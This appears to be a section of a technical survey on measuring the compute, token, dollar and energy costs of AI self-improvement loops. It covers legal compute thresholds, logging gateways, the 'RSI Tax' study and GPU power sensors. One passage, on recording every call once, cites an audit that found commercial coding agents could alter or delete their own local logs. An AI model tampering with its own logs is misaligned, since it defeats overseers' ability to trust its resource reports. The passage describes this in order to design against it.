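Casper and colleagues wrote their principles for lawmakers, who increasingly use cost and compute to decide which AI models need more oversight. They wanted rules that are hard to game, don't discourage safety work and apply in the same way across companies:

1. Count all the technical costs and compute that the developer used in making the model, including work that didn't feed directly into the final version.
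2. Leave out the cost of open resources that the developer got free from others.
3. Leave out work that the developer did only to reduce risks to society, provided that it didn't also make the model more capable.
4. Allow reasonable estimates where exact figures aren't practical.
5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check, with reasons for estimates and exemptions.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and for compute, so that passing either one is enough to trigger a requirement.
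7. Update the thresholds and the counting rules regularly.

The sixth principle exists because developers can trade compute for money. Machine-made data uses a lot of compute but is cheap, while human-made data is expensive and uses no compute. A developer who faced only one threshold could stay below it by choosing one kind of data over the other.

The third principle, which exempts safety tests from the count, makes more sense in law than in a research report. A law that counted safety tests would give developers a reason to run fewer of them. But the tests still use electricity and money, and a report can list them on a separate line without discouraging anyone from running them. The exemption is also easy to abuse, because a developer can describe ordinary capability work as safety work. Casper and colleagues would require a justification that auditors can check.

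The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are major AI companies, recommends a narrower count in its *Issue Brief*. It says developers shouldn't include discarded versions or branches of a model, because the final model doesn't explicitly contain information from them. It also says they shouldn't include recomputation, in which a computer saves memory during training by deleting intermediate results and calculating them again later. The Forum's reason is that the extra operations don't make the model more capable.

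The Forum also counts each separately trained model on its own, even if several work together in one product, and accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5 percent. Casper and colleagues agree that developers should be allowed to approximate, but they object to the exclusions, which they think would let developers hide large parts of their work from regulators.

This dispute is partly about what the number is for. The Forum wants a proxy for how capable a finished model is, and its argument for excluding recomputation is strong for that purpose, because repeating a calculation doesn't teach the model anything new. The argument fails for an energy account, because the chips used electricity both times.

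The Forum's argument about discarded branches is weaker, even if its premises are accepted. Suppose a developer trains 100 versions of a model and releases the best. The released model contains no weights from the other 99, but the developer chose it by comparing it with them, and that comparison is a large part of why it's good. Self-improvement loops work almost entirely by such comparisons. Counting each separately trained model on its own also works poorly for a loop in which one model proposes changes, another runs tasks and a third judges them, because no single total would cover the whole process.

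But the broad rule has no natural stopping point. A company's basic research may help ten later models, and Casper and colleagues accept that some cases will stay unclear. They rely on itemised reports to make the developer's choices visible. That seems the best available answer, because a reader who disagrees with a boundary can remove a line from an itemised report but can't add one the developer never recorded. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has urged standards bodies to agree on a common method, as accountants have for money.

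### Training compute in law

In the EU and California, some developers' legal duties depend on how much compute they used in training. Under the EU's AI Act, a model normally counts as a general-purpose model if it took more than $10^{23}$ FLOP to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. Its provider must document how it was made. Above $10^{25}$ FLOP, the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks and take on further safety duties.

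The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count training compute. In July 2026, *EU AI Act News* (2026), an update from the law firm Mayer Brown, still gave $10^{23}$ floating-point operations as the current threshold for a general-purpose model. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Its power to fine providers began on 2 August 2026.

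For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to changing the model's parameters (its weights). To decide whether a model poses systemic risk, it uses a broader cumulative total, which covers most work that makes the model more capable. The cumulative total falls between the other two approaches:

| Activity | Casper and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | EU cumulative total |
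| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discarded versions and failed experiments | Count | Leave out discarded versions | Leave out if they help only through lessons people learn |
| Recomputation to save memory | Count | Leave out | Leave out |
| Evaluation | Count, unless it only reduces risks to society | No stated rule | Leave out if purely diagnostic |
| Synthetic data that isn't public | Count | No stated rule | Count, with discarded samples |
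| Training a teacher model | Count | No stated rule | Leave out |
| Somebody else's open model as a starting point | Leave out | No stated rule | Count |

Under the EU's rule, DeepSeek could also have left out the compute used to train R1, but it would have had to count the compute used to generate private training data for DeepSeek-V3 with R1.

Two of the EU's exemptions are hard to apply to self-improvement loops. The Commission's guidelines exempt failed experiments when they help only through "lessons learnt by humans", but in a loop, an AI system rather than a human may read the record of a failed experiment and use it to propose the next change. The guidelines also exempt purely diagnostic evaluations, which doesn't fit an evaluation that decides which version to keep. On a plain reading, both the failed experiments and the evaluations should count when the loop changes a model's weights.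 The guidelines don't discuss this case, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority.

Providers may choose their own estimation method as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30 percent. If a provider reports $8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, the true figure could therefore be as high as $1.04 \times 10^{25}$, which is over the threshold for systemic risk.

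California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets its threshold at $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU's higher threshold. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* also describes the total as cumulative. A model that repeatedly retrains itself would therefore keep adding to its total. The definition has no detailed list like the EU's, so it is less clear whether compute used for synthetic data, teacher models and rejected versions counts.

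Neither law is a good guide to the resources used by a loop that changes only a harness. The model's weights stay the same, so the loop probably adds nothing to the model's training compute, however much compute it uses or however much the agent improves. Epoch AI similarly points out that Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code makes a model much more useful for programming without further training. *FLOP around and find out LLM training workload size* notes that both laws' thresholds currently depend entirely on developers' self-reports.

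### One loop, three totals

Suppose a small company downloads an open language model and builds a loop to improve it. In each of 40 rounds, the loop generates training data and trains a candidate model on it. Six candidates are good enough to keep, 30 fail their tests, and four crash halfway through training. The company also uses 700 GPU-hours for tuning and 300 for training a teacher model before the run, and 60 for testing for dangerous behaviour afterwards.

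A narrow boundary, similar to the Forum's, covers only the training of the kept versions. A wider one covers the whole run, from the first round to the last. The widest follows Casper and colleagues in covering the whole project except the open model and the safety tests.

| Activity | Kept versions (GPU-hours) | Whole run (GPU-hours) | Whole project (GPU-hours) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training 6 kept candidates | 120 | 120 | 120 |
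| Training 30 rejected candidates | – | 600 | 600 |
| 4 crashed training runs | – | 40 | 40 |
| Testing 36 candidates | – | 540 | 540 |
| The outer loop's model calls | – | 80 | 80 |
| Generating training data | – | 200 | 200 |
| Training the teacher | – | – | 300 |
| Tuning before the run | – | – | 700 |
| Total | 120 | 1,580 | 2,580 |
| Cost at USD 2 per GPU-hour | USD 240 | USD 3,160 | USD 5,160 |

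The largest total is more than 21 times the smallest for the same work. If a rival reached the same score with a project that cost USD 1,500 in all, the loop would appear to cost one-sixth as much as the rival's project under the narrow boundary and more than three times as much under the widest one. A comparison is fair only if both sides use the same boundary.

If the open model took 400,000 GPU-hours to train, that training, rather than the loop, would make up almost all of the EU's cumulative total. The company wouldn't normally take on the legal duties of a model provider, because under the guidelines that happens only when a modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

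### Spreading the cost over use

None of these totals includes the resources used once people start using the improved system. Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that AI researchers should adopt life cycle assessment, a method engineers use to add up the resources a product needs from raw materials to disposal. The international standards ISO 14040 and 14044 divide the method into four stages: the analyst sets the goal and boundary, lists the resources used, converts them into effects such as carbon emissions, and interprets the result.

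An assessment needs a functional unit, a fixed amount of useful service. For a language model, it might be one batch of processed queries. For a self-improving coding agent, one solved task is a better unit than one token, because an agent that uses twice as many tokens per task hasn't done twice as much for its user.

Fernandez and colleagues calculate the cost of one unit as

$$C_{\text{unit}} = C_{\text{use}} + \frac{t}{T}\,C_{\text{hardware}} + \frac{C_{\text{experiments}} + C_{\text{training}}}{N}$$

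where $C_{\text{use}}$ is the cost of running the model for one unit, $C_{\text{hardware}}$ is the cost of making the hardware, $t$ is the hardware time that the unit is responsible for, $T$ is the hardware's usable life, and $N$ is the number of units the model will deliver before it is retired. For a self-improvement loop, the search cost goes in the last term.

Suppose the invented company's original agent cost USD 0.50 per solved task and the improved one costs USD 0.40. Rental prices already cover the hardware, so the middle term drops out of a dollar account. Including the whole-project total of USD 5,160 raises the improved agent's cost to about USD 0.92 per task if it solves 10,000 tasks in its lifetime, but to just over USD 0.40 if it solves a million. The project pays for itself after 51,600 tasks. The narrow boundary would put that point at 2,400 tasks, so a company that expected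 10,000 would wrongly conclude that the project was worth the money.

The middle term matters for carbon. Fernandez and colleagues assume that a GPU lasts four years, or about 35,000 hours. The virtual cell project's 2,020 GPU-hours would then be assigned about 6 percent of the emissions from making one GPU. If GPUs were idle half the time, that share should arguably double, because all the manufacturing emissions would be divided among half as many hours of use. Fernandez and colleagues say it is still an open question how to divide these emissions.

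A bigger weakness is that nobody knows $N$ when a model is new. In an example based on the open model OLMo 2, Fernandez and colleagues found that emissions per query depended heavily on the model's lifetime use until it had answered at least tens of billions of queries. A developer can make the resource use of almost any search look small by choosing an optimistic $N$. Publishing the undivided total next to the per-unit figure for several values of $N$ would prevent this.

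Counting only the resources used to run a model may be a fair approximation for a popular product. Fernandez and colleagues cite reports that running models took 70 percent of AI power use at Meta and 60 percent at Google. Some critics think the full assessment is unnecessary because one stage usually dominates, but most research systems are never used at that scale. If a self-improving agent solves a few hundred benchmark tasks and is never used again, the search accounts for nearly all of its resource use.

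## Counting the compute of a self-improvement loop

Once a report has stated its boundary, somebody has to measure everything inside it. The choice of unit matters because the same loop can appear to use little compute in one unit and a lot in another.

### FLOP and GPU-hours

When a language model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. A model with $N$ parameters therefore needs about $2N$ FLOP per token. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and takes about twice as much arithmetic again. For a model trained on $D$ tokens, and later used to process $T$ tokens,

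$$C_{\text{train}} \approx 6ND \qquad C_{\text{use}} \approx 2NT$$

$T$ includes the tokens the model generates and also those it reads for the first time.

In these rules, $N$ has to be the number of parameters the model uses for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token, so using the larger number would overstate its compute 18-fold. The rules also leave out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the earlier ones. In a standard design with $L$ layers of width $d$, attention adds about $4Ldn$ FLOP for a token that has $n$ tokens before it. For a model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and a width of 4,096, attention takes as much arithmetic as everything else once the text reaches about 30,000 tokens, and more than three times as much at 100,000. Coding agents often work with texts that long, so $2N$ can seriously underestimate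 their compute per token.

FLOP totals have two other limitations. Many providers don't publish $N$, so a team that rents a closed model can count its tokens but can only guess at the FLOP. The model's FLOP also exclude running compilers and test suites on CPUs, which is a large part of a coding loop's work.

A GPU-hour is easier to record, because a cluster's scheduler logs it automatically. To convert GPU-hours into FLOP, a reader needs the utilisation $U$, the fraction of the chip's peak speed that goes into the model's arithmetic:

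$$\text{FLOP} = \text{GPU-hours} \times 3{,}600 \times \text{peak FLOP per second} \times U$$

DeepSeek-V3 is a useful check because its token count and GPU-hours are both public. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so $6ND$ gives about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Dividing by its 2.664 million pre-training GPU-hours gives about $3.4 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP per second on each chip. That is 35 percent of the chip's peak at 16-bit precision, but 17 percent of its peak at 8-bit precision, which DeepSeek used for most of the heavy arithmetic. A utilisation figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the report says which peak it refers to.

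Utilisation is usually much lower when a model generates text. The chip must read all the model's weights from memory to produce each token, and if it serves only one request at a time, it spends nearly all its time waiting for memory. An 8-billion-parameter model stored at 16-bit precision takes up 16 gigabytes, so a chip that reads 3.35 terabytes per second can read the weights about 209 times a second. Generating one token per read uses around 0.3 percent of the arithmetic that a chip like DeepSeek's can do. Providers raise utilisation by processing many requests together.

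This example of a full conversion uses invented but plausible numbers and ignores attention to keep it short. A loop runs the 8-billion-parameter model on rented chips with a peak of $10^{15}$ FLOP per second. It reads 200 million new input tokens and generates 10 million output tokens.

| Step | Reading | Generating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens | 200 million | 10 million |
| FLOP, at $2N$ per token | $3.2 \times 10^{18}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{17}$ |
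| Assumed utilisation | 40% | 2% |
| GPU-hours | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Rent at USD 2 per GPU-hour | USD 4.44 | USD 4.44 |

Generating takes as much GPU time as reading 20 times as many tokens, which is one reason providers charge more for output. The total is 4.4 GPU-hours and about USD 9. But if the chips also stand idle for three quarters of the reserved time while candidates run their tests, the loop will have used 17.8 GPU-hours and USD 36, with exactly the same tokens and FLOP. (Energy needs its own measurement, because an idle GPU-hour and a busy one draw different amounts of power.)

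### Tokens, calls and prices

A language model keeps no state between calls, so an agent's harness resends the whole conversation at every turn. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, the 50th call sends 100,000 tokens. The 50 calls together send 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or 2.55 million tokens, and all but 100,000 of those are repeats.

Providers reduce this waste with prompt caching. They store the results of processing a prompt, and if the next prompt starts with the same text, they reuse the stored results and charge less for that part. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) lists the prices of several models in January 2026. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a million tokens cost USD 3.00 as ordinary input, USD 3.75 as input written to the cache, USD 0.30 as input read from the cache, and USD 15.00 as output. At those prices, the input for the 50 calls costs USD 7.65 without caching. With caching, writing 100,000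 new tokens and reading 2.45 million old ones costs USD 1.11.

Savings of this size are normal for agents. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) reports that one organisation's coding agents sent Claude Opus 15.31 billion input tokens, about 480,000 per request. The cache supplied 99.3 percent of those tokens, which cut the cost by 88.6 percent compared with ordinary input prices.

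A bill for model calls therefore has at least four parts:

$$\text{cost} = T_{\text{new}}\,p_{\text{in}} + T_{\text{write}}\,p_{\text{write}} + T_{\text{read}}\,p_{\text{read}} + T_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}}$$

Each $T$ is a number of tokens and each $p$ is a price. Someone who logs only the total number of input tokens can't fill in this formula later. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (2026) logged only this total, so it estimates its cache savings from the average number of turns, treating every agent's conversation as identical.

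Many models also write hidden reasoning before they answer. Providers normally charge for it at the output price, but they don't all report it the same way. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026) compares logged tokens with actual bills for thousands of runs of the coding agent Claude Code. The logged output seemed to include the reasoning for Sonnet 5 but not for Haiku 4.5. As Haiku's reasoning setting went up, the share of its bill not explained by the logged tokens grew from 11.0 to 18.3 percent, equivalent to 753 to 1,283 extra output tokens per run. The logs showed only about 780 output tokens per run, so the missing tokens may have outnumbered the recorded ones.

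Models also split text into tokens differently, so a million tokens from one model isn't the same amount of text or work as a million from another. Comparing token totals is safest when every method uses the same model.

Model calls are easy to count, but their number is an even poorer measure of cost. In Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada's *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), a language model judge compares two candidate agents at a time. One comparison cost about 1 cent with an open model and 4.4 cents with GPT-5.4.

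Dollars combine all token types into one number, but a price change can alter which method looks cheaper. *Think or Remember* (2026) compares agents that drop old text from their prompts with agents that keep it. The same 103 pairs of runs give opposite rankings depending on which of three cache-pricing rules the reader applies. Some charges are also easy to miss, such as Google's separate fee for storing cached text, which was USD 4.50 per million tokens per hour in January 2026. Prompts shorter than a minimum length (1,024 or 4,096 tokens for the models in the price list) can't use the cache.

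Publishing the formula and the prices lets readers catch mistakes. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) lists GPT-5's cached input at a tenth of the ordinary input price, but its cost formula charges a fifth. One of these figures may be a misprint. If 99 percent of an agent's input came from the cache, using the wrong price would change the input bill by a factor of almost two. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) handles a similar problem well by disclosing it. Its cost figures leave out GPT-5.4's surcharge for long prompts, and the paper says this probably favours the rival system, which uses longer prompts.

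### Fewer tokens can cost more

Many tools are meant to make agents cheaper by shortening what the model reads. Weinberger and Hozez tested three of them on 103 coding tasks. They ran each task with plain Claude Code and with each tool, in random order and from identical copies of the code, for 2,908 runs in all. One tool removed 38.4 percent of the tokens in the agent's command output but raised the bill by 6.8 percent (95 percent confidence interval 2.8 to 11.3). Another raised the bill by 48.4 percent. The third removed almost nothing and may have lowered the bill slightly.

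The breakdown of the bill explains most of this. Writing to the cache made up 44.3 percent of the bill and reading from it 35.4 percent, while output made up 10.4 percent and uncached input 1.3 percent. Weinberger and Hozez couldn't explain the remaining 8.7 percent from the logs. In a separate breakdown by content, about three quarters of the cost came from the fixed instructions and tool descriptions that Claude Code sends with every call. Command output accounted for only 3.3 percent, so removing 38.4 percent of it could save about 1.3 percent of the bill at best. A few extra turns can easily cancel that saving, because each turn sends the whole conversation again. Agents using this tool took 4.69 turns on average, compared with 4.46 without it.

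These were short tasks, and plain Claude Code already solved 96 percent of them. Compression might save more for an agent that reads huge log files for hours, but a smaller experiment with long sessions also found no reliable saving.

Shortening a prompt can also invalidate much of the cache. *Context Has a Price* (2026) explains that changing an early part of a prompt makes the provider process everything after it again. At the Sonnet 4.5 prices above, reading a 100,000-token prompt from the cache costs 3 cents. If the harness deletes 2,000 tokens from the beginning, the provider has to write the other 98,000 to the cache again, which costs about 37 cents. Each later turn is then 0.06 cents cheaper, so the deletion takes more than 560 turns to pay for itself. This matters for self-improvement because an outer loop that edits the agent's instructions changes the beginning of every prompt.

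Cost per attempt can also mislead when cheaper attempts fail more often. Weinberger and Hozez therefore prefer the cost per success, which divides the cost of all attempts, including failures, by the number of successes. They also tested 29 coding tasks, giving the model one chance to write a fix for each. Compression made each attempt 17 percent cheaper but doubled the cost per solved task, because the model solved two tasks instead of five. With so few successes, the size of the effect is very uncertain, but the example shows that cost per success can rise even when cost per attempt falls.

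### Recording every call once

The outer loop, the candidates and any judge all call models, often at the same time. If each program keeps its own log, some calls will be logged twice and others missed. It is safer to send every call through a single gateway like RSIGym's, which records each one. The gateway should also hold the provider's key, so the other programs can't call the provider directly.

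*Knowledge-Centric Self-Improvement* (Wang, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this arrangement. Its system leaves the agents unchanged and improves a shared collection of notes. Agents attempt tasks, discuss the results in a forum, and condense the discussion into advice for the next generation. The reported cost covers every model call, including those for the forum and the final condensing. When Wang and colleagues reran two older systems for comparison, the Darwin Gödel Machine and HyperAgents, they also counted the tokens the systems used to modify themselves. They converted all the tokens into dollars, with separate rates for writing to and reading from the cache. On Polyglot, their system's runs cost USD 126 on average, and the rerun of the Darwin Gödel Machine cost USD 281.

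For those reruns, Wang and colleagues put the agents in isolated containers whose only outside connection was a single proxy. The proxy let through traffic to the model provider and, where necessary, to a public library of software packages. This was meant to stop agents from looking up the answers online, but it also makes unrecorded model calls much harder. A proxy of this type passes encrypted traffic without reading it, so it can detect that an agent contacted the provider but not how many tokens the call used. Wang and colleagues got the token counts from the usage records of individual calls. A gateway that makes the calls on the agents' behalf could both restrict traffic and count tokens.

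| What to record for each call | Why |
| --- | --- |
| The provider's request identifier | Shows when two logs contain the same call |
| Which attempt it was, and whether it failed | Keeps retries in the total |
| New, cache-write, cache-read, output and reasoning tokens | Allows new totals under other prices |
| Role: outer loop, inner agent or judge | Separates search cost from execution cost |
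| Candidate and round | Shows what the rejected candidates cost |
| Model version, settings and time | Identifies the right price list |

*The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) used request identifiers to avoid counting a call twice when it appeared in several logs. It also checked whether the provider's output figure already included reasoning tokens before adding them. Retries, however, should be counted as separate requests. If a call fails halfway and the harness repeats it, the provider may charge for both attempts, even though the agent receives only one answer. Wang and colleagues' system reruns a task up to three times after a crash or timeout, and its reported cost includes the failed attempts.

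The role tag is the hardest to add afterwards. An agent that edits its own code uses the same model for editing and for solving tasks, so the two kinds of call can look identical in a provider's log. The harness should tag each call when it makes it, because the call's role is available at that point.

A self-modifying agent shouldn't be able to change how its resource use is measured or recorded. *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) lets agents rewrite their entire code, but the files they can change don't include the program that calls the model, enforces the spending limits and keeps the records. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) recommends the same separation and cites an audit that found commercial coding agents could alter or delete their own local logs.

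At the end, the builder should compare the log with the provider's bill. Weinberger and Hozez did this for each run and learned which prices applied, since assuming a longer-lasting and more expensive type of cache gave totals that were 23 to 33 percent too high. They also learned to check the total as well as the typical run. For each of the three models, the median run matched its bill to within 1 percent, yet 8.7 percent of all the money remained unexplained. They say that their wider research programme used much more than the runs they analysed, but they give no total because they have no log that adds it up.

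### Testing costs more than proposing

A builder who tags calls by role can see which part of the loop uses the most compute. Fu and colleagues publish such a breakdown for SIFT, their system that searches for better coding agents on Polyglot.

| Step | Model | Model cost | Processor time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Propose one change | GPT-5 mini | USD 0.12 | 0.186 CPU-hours |
| Compare two agents | GPT-5.4 | USD 0.044 | 0.0042 CPU-hours |
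| Test one agent on 50 tasks | o3-mini | USD 6.00 | 2.6 CPU-hours |

Testing a candidate costs 50 times as much as proposing it and takes 14 times as much processor time. The cost ratio depends on the models, since each step uses a different one, and a more expensive proposer would lower it.

Fu and colleagues use the judge to choose which candidates to test. Comparing a new candidate with ten existing ones costs about USD 0.44, a fourteenth of the price of a full test. The judge's only input is the agents' code, but in one run its ranking agreed fairly well with the test scores (a rank correlation of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement). Across three complete searches, judging accounted for 12 to 29 percent of the model bill.

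The reported cost of one search, USD 34.30, covers model calls but not the 224 CPU-hours the search also used. At an assumed price of 5 cents per CPU-hour, those would add about USD 11, or a third. For what appears to be the same configuration with o3-mini, Fu and colleagues also report USD 150 and 42 CPU-hours for 30 steps in one place, and USD 86.80 and 59 CPU-hours for 20 steps in another. These figures may describe different runs, and an identifier for each run would show whether they do.

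### The "RSI Tax"

RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, and Zhang, Li and Wang define the RSI Tax as the number of tokens an agent uses to improve itself. They count every token of an attempted update, even if the agent ends up keeping its old version. Reading a learned note while solving a task counts as task execution. If $N_{\text{task}}$ is the number of input and output tokens used on tasks and $N_{\text{RSI}}$ is the tax, then

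$$N_{\text{total}} = N_{\text{task}} + N_{\text{RSI}} \qquad \rho = \frac{N_{\text{RSI}}}{N_{\text{task}}}$$

where $\rho$ is the tax rate. At a rate of 100 percent, the agent uses as many tokens on improving itself as on its work.

Zhang, Li and Wang gave their agents a stream of tasks, as a user would, and scored each task before the agent could learn from it. Most studies instead improve an agent first and test it later. One stream had 105 software tasks in seven chains of 15, and the agents forgot what they had learned when a new chain began. The other had the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 in a fixed order, and the agents kept what they had learned throughout. The researchers ran both streams with two models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Luna.

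The study compared six methods, all starting from the same agent. Static leaves the agent unchanged. ReasoningBank saves lessons from past tasks and looks them up later. EvoSkill searches for reusable skills, Meta-Harness searches for better harness code, and RRSI also rewrites the harness but discourages changes that only suit particular tasks. The sixth, Simple Reflection with Notes (SRN), is the study's own baseline. After every four tasks, the model reviews the ones it failed and revises a single note of at most 2,048 tokens, which it reads before each new task. SRN never tests whether a new note is better than the old one.

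Each cell gives the share of tasks solved and the total tokens, including the tax.

| Method | Software tasks, DeepSeek | Software tasks, GPT-6 Luna | Terminal tasks, DeepSeek | Terminal tasks, GPT-6 Luna |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Static | 43.8%, 488M | 38.1%, 180M | 69.7%, 186M | 66.3%, 79M |
| ReasoningBank | 40.0%, 521M | 37.1%, 191M | 69.7%, 199M | 67.4%, 85M |
| Meta-Harness | 45.7%, 977M | 40.0%, 496M | 77.5%, 763M | 65.2%, 318M |
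| EvoSkill | 41.0%, 1,167M | 40.0%, 612M | 71.9%, 899M | 68.5%, 359M |
| RRSI | 44.8%, 1,093M | 39.0%, 574M | 74.2%, 606M | 61.8%, 454M |
| SRN | 48.6%, 493M | 41.0%, 157M | 78.7%, 215M | 68.5%, 87M |

SRN matched or beat the accuracy of Meta-Harness, EvoSkill and RRSI in all four settings. On average it used 65.6 percent fewer tokens than Meta-Harness, 68.2 percent fewer than RRSI and 71.0 percent fewer than EvoSkill. It solved 4.7 percentage points more of the tasks than the static agent and used 3.6 percent more tokens.

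The tax rate was between 109 and 393 percent for Meta-Harness, EvoSkill and RRSI, but stayed below 0.4 percent for SRN. Zhang, Li and Wang divided the tax into verification (testing current and proposed versions), exploration (gathering and analysing experience) and writing the change. Verification made up 74.8 percent of the tax for Meta-Harness, 78.1 percent for EvoSkill and 93.6 percent for RRSI, which fits the cost breakdown from SIFT.

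Some of this testing couldn't have helped. In one update, Meta-Harness's current version had already scored 100 percent on the test tasks, and a new version had to score higher to be accepted. The loop still used 603,841 tokens to test one. For Meta-Harness, 52.8 percent of the tax went to versions that never ran on a later task. For ReasoningBank, 63.6 percent went to things the agent never used, though its total tax was small.

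Leaving out the tax can reverse a comparison. On the terminal tasks with DeepSeek, Meta-Harness used 184 million tokens for task execution and SRN used 214 million. With the tax included, Meta-Harness used more than three times as many tokens as SRN.

Zhang, Li and Wang name several limits to these results. They used two models, seven chains of software tasks and one ordering of the terminal tasks, and they say repeated runs are needed to see how stable the comparisons are. A version that was never used wasn't necessarily wasted, because testing it might have influenced later changes. The notes that were used may not have helped either. The experiment also doesn't show which part of SRN's design made it work.

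The accuracy differences are often tiny. On the terminal tasks with DeepSeek, SRN solved 70 tasks and Meta-Harness solved 69. These differences don't show that SRN finds better agents, but the differences in token use are far too large to be due to chance.

A more serious objection is that the setup put the methods that used the most tokens at a disadvantage. Some of them are designed to search once, on a fixed set of tasks, and then use the result. Here they had to search again every few tasks, using only the latest two or four tasks as a test. This affected EvoSkill most. Whenever the test tasks changed, the study's version of EvoSkill retested all its saved programs, which the original method doesn't do. This retesting accounts for 54 percent of its tax, but even without it, EvoSkill would have used about twice as many tokens as SRN.

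The study counts cached tokens in full, and about 98 percent of the tax for Meta-Harness and EvoSkill was input tokens, so the tax in dollars was probably much smaller than the token totals suggest. The tax rate may not change much when measured in dollars, though, because verification mostly consists of running the agent on tasks, and its mix of cached and new tokens should resemble that of ordinary task execution.

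### When the search pays for itself

If a search costs $S$, and it lowers the average cost of a task from $e_0$ to $e_1$, it breaks even after

$$n = \frac{S}{e_0 - e_1}$$

tasks. On the terminal tasks with DeepSeek, Meta-Harness used 578.45 million tokens on self-improvement. Its task execution took 184.13 million tokens, compared with 185.55 million for the static agent. That saves 1.42 million tokens over 89 tasks, or about 16,000 per task, so token savings alone would repay the search after some 36,000 tasks. The estimate is rough. The execution total covers every version that Meta-Harness used along the way, and the final version may have been cheaper to run than the average one.

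The calculation also gives no value to Meta-Harness's higher accuracy. It solved 69 of the 89 tasks, and the static agent solved 62. If $\Delta a$ is the gain in the share of tasks solved and $v$ is the value of one more solved task, the formula becomes

$$n = \frac{S}{e_0 - e_1 + v\,\Delta a}$$

The static agent used about 3 million tokens for each task it solved. If an extra solved task is worth that many tokens, Meta-Harness breaks even after about 2,300 tasks instead of 36,000. An extra solved task could be worth far more, since the static agent can't solve some tasks however often it tries. The seven-task difference could also be partly luck.

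Other searches recover the compute they use much sooner. Shah and Kathrotia, at Google, improved a simple coding harness one module at a time and kept only changes that passed a test. Average use fell from 114,800 to 46,700 tokens per task, and they calculate that these savings make up for the search's 100 test runs in fewer than 100 tasks. In that calculation they don't mention the tokens used by the model that wrote the changes, so the true number of tasks is probably higher. The original harness also had a lot of waste to remove. It solved only 2 of 40 held-out tasks, and most of its runs used up all their turns rereading large files.

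SelfSearch has a low search cost because it doesn't test its candidates on benchmark tasks. Instead, the agents learn from records of their past self-edits. The search cost USD 4.03 with DeepSeek models. Yang and colleagues also publish what the agents cost to run, so readers can calculate the break-even points in dollars. The SelfSearch rows below are for the "capability" agent, one of the two that each search produces.

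| Search | Search cost | Saving per task | Tasks to break even |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta-Harness, terminal tasks, DeepSeek | 578.45M tokens | 16,000 tokens | About 36,000 |
| SRN, software tasks, GPT-6 Luna | 0.40M tokens | 219,000 tokens | 2 |
| Shah and Kathrotia's modular search | 100 test runs | 68,100 tokens | Under 100 |
| SelfSearch, SWE-bench Multilingual, DeepSeek | USD 4.03 | USD 0.0200 | About 200 |
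| SelfSearch, Terminal-Bench, DeepSeek | USD 4.03 | USD 0.0037 | About 1,100 |
| SelfSearch, Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 | USD 6.52 | None | Never |

The same search can have very different break-even points, depending on the tasks that follow it. Shah and Kathrotia therefore want developers to report search compute and running compute separately, so that readers can calculate the total for their own number of tasks.

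"Never" in the last row means only that the search never pays for itself through savings, because the GPT-5.6 agent costs USD 0.0007 more per task than the original. However, it solves 55.1 percent of the Terminal-Bench tasks instead of 43.8 percent. For someone who values an extra solved task at USD 1, the search pays for itself after about 58 tasks.

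## Measuring energy

Energy is power added up over time, usually in kilowatt-hours (kWh). Most meters read power at intervals, so in practice the total is

$$E \approx \sum_i P_i\,\Delta t$$

where $P_i$ is the power at reading $i$ and $\Delta t$ is the time between readings. The total will be wrong if the readings don't represent the time between them, or if the meter covers only part of the equipment. For a loop that runs for hours, missing equipment usually causes the larger error.

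| Level | Instrument | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPU | Power sensor or energy counter on the card | Everything outside the card |
| Processor and main memory | Counters in the processor, such as Intel's RAPL | Fans, disks, losses in the power supply |
| Whole server | Meter at the plug or in the rack | Shared switches and storage, room cooling |
| Network and storage | Meters on their own racks | How much each job is responsible for |
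| Building | Site meter, usually published as a PUE | Differences between jobs, hours and seasons |

### The sensor on the GPU

An NVIDIA GPU measures its own power with small resistors in its supply circuit, and programs can read the result through the nvidia-smi command or the NVML software library. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, examined these readings on more than 70 GPUs and checked some of them against an external meter. They found that the readings were accurate to about 5 percent, which is 35 watts on a 700-watt card, rather than to within the 5 watts given in NVIDIA's documentation. The error differs from card to card but is almost constant for each card, so comparing two programs on the same GPU is much more reliable than comparing them on different GPUs.

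On the A100 and H100, two common data-centre GPUs, the sensor's standard instant reading also averages power over only 25 milliseconds out of every 100. If a program's power use rises and falls in step with the sensor, the readings can be badly wrong. One short program on an A100 gave readings anywhere from 80 to 200 watts. When Yang and colleagues ran nine programs once each and relied on the readings, the energy figures were off by 39 percent on average. They cut this error to about 5 percent by running each program 32 times in a row or for at least five seconds, adding short delays so that the sensor measured different parts of it, doing four separate trials, and discarding the readings from the start, when the reported power was still catching up with the actual power.

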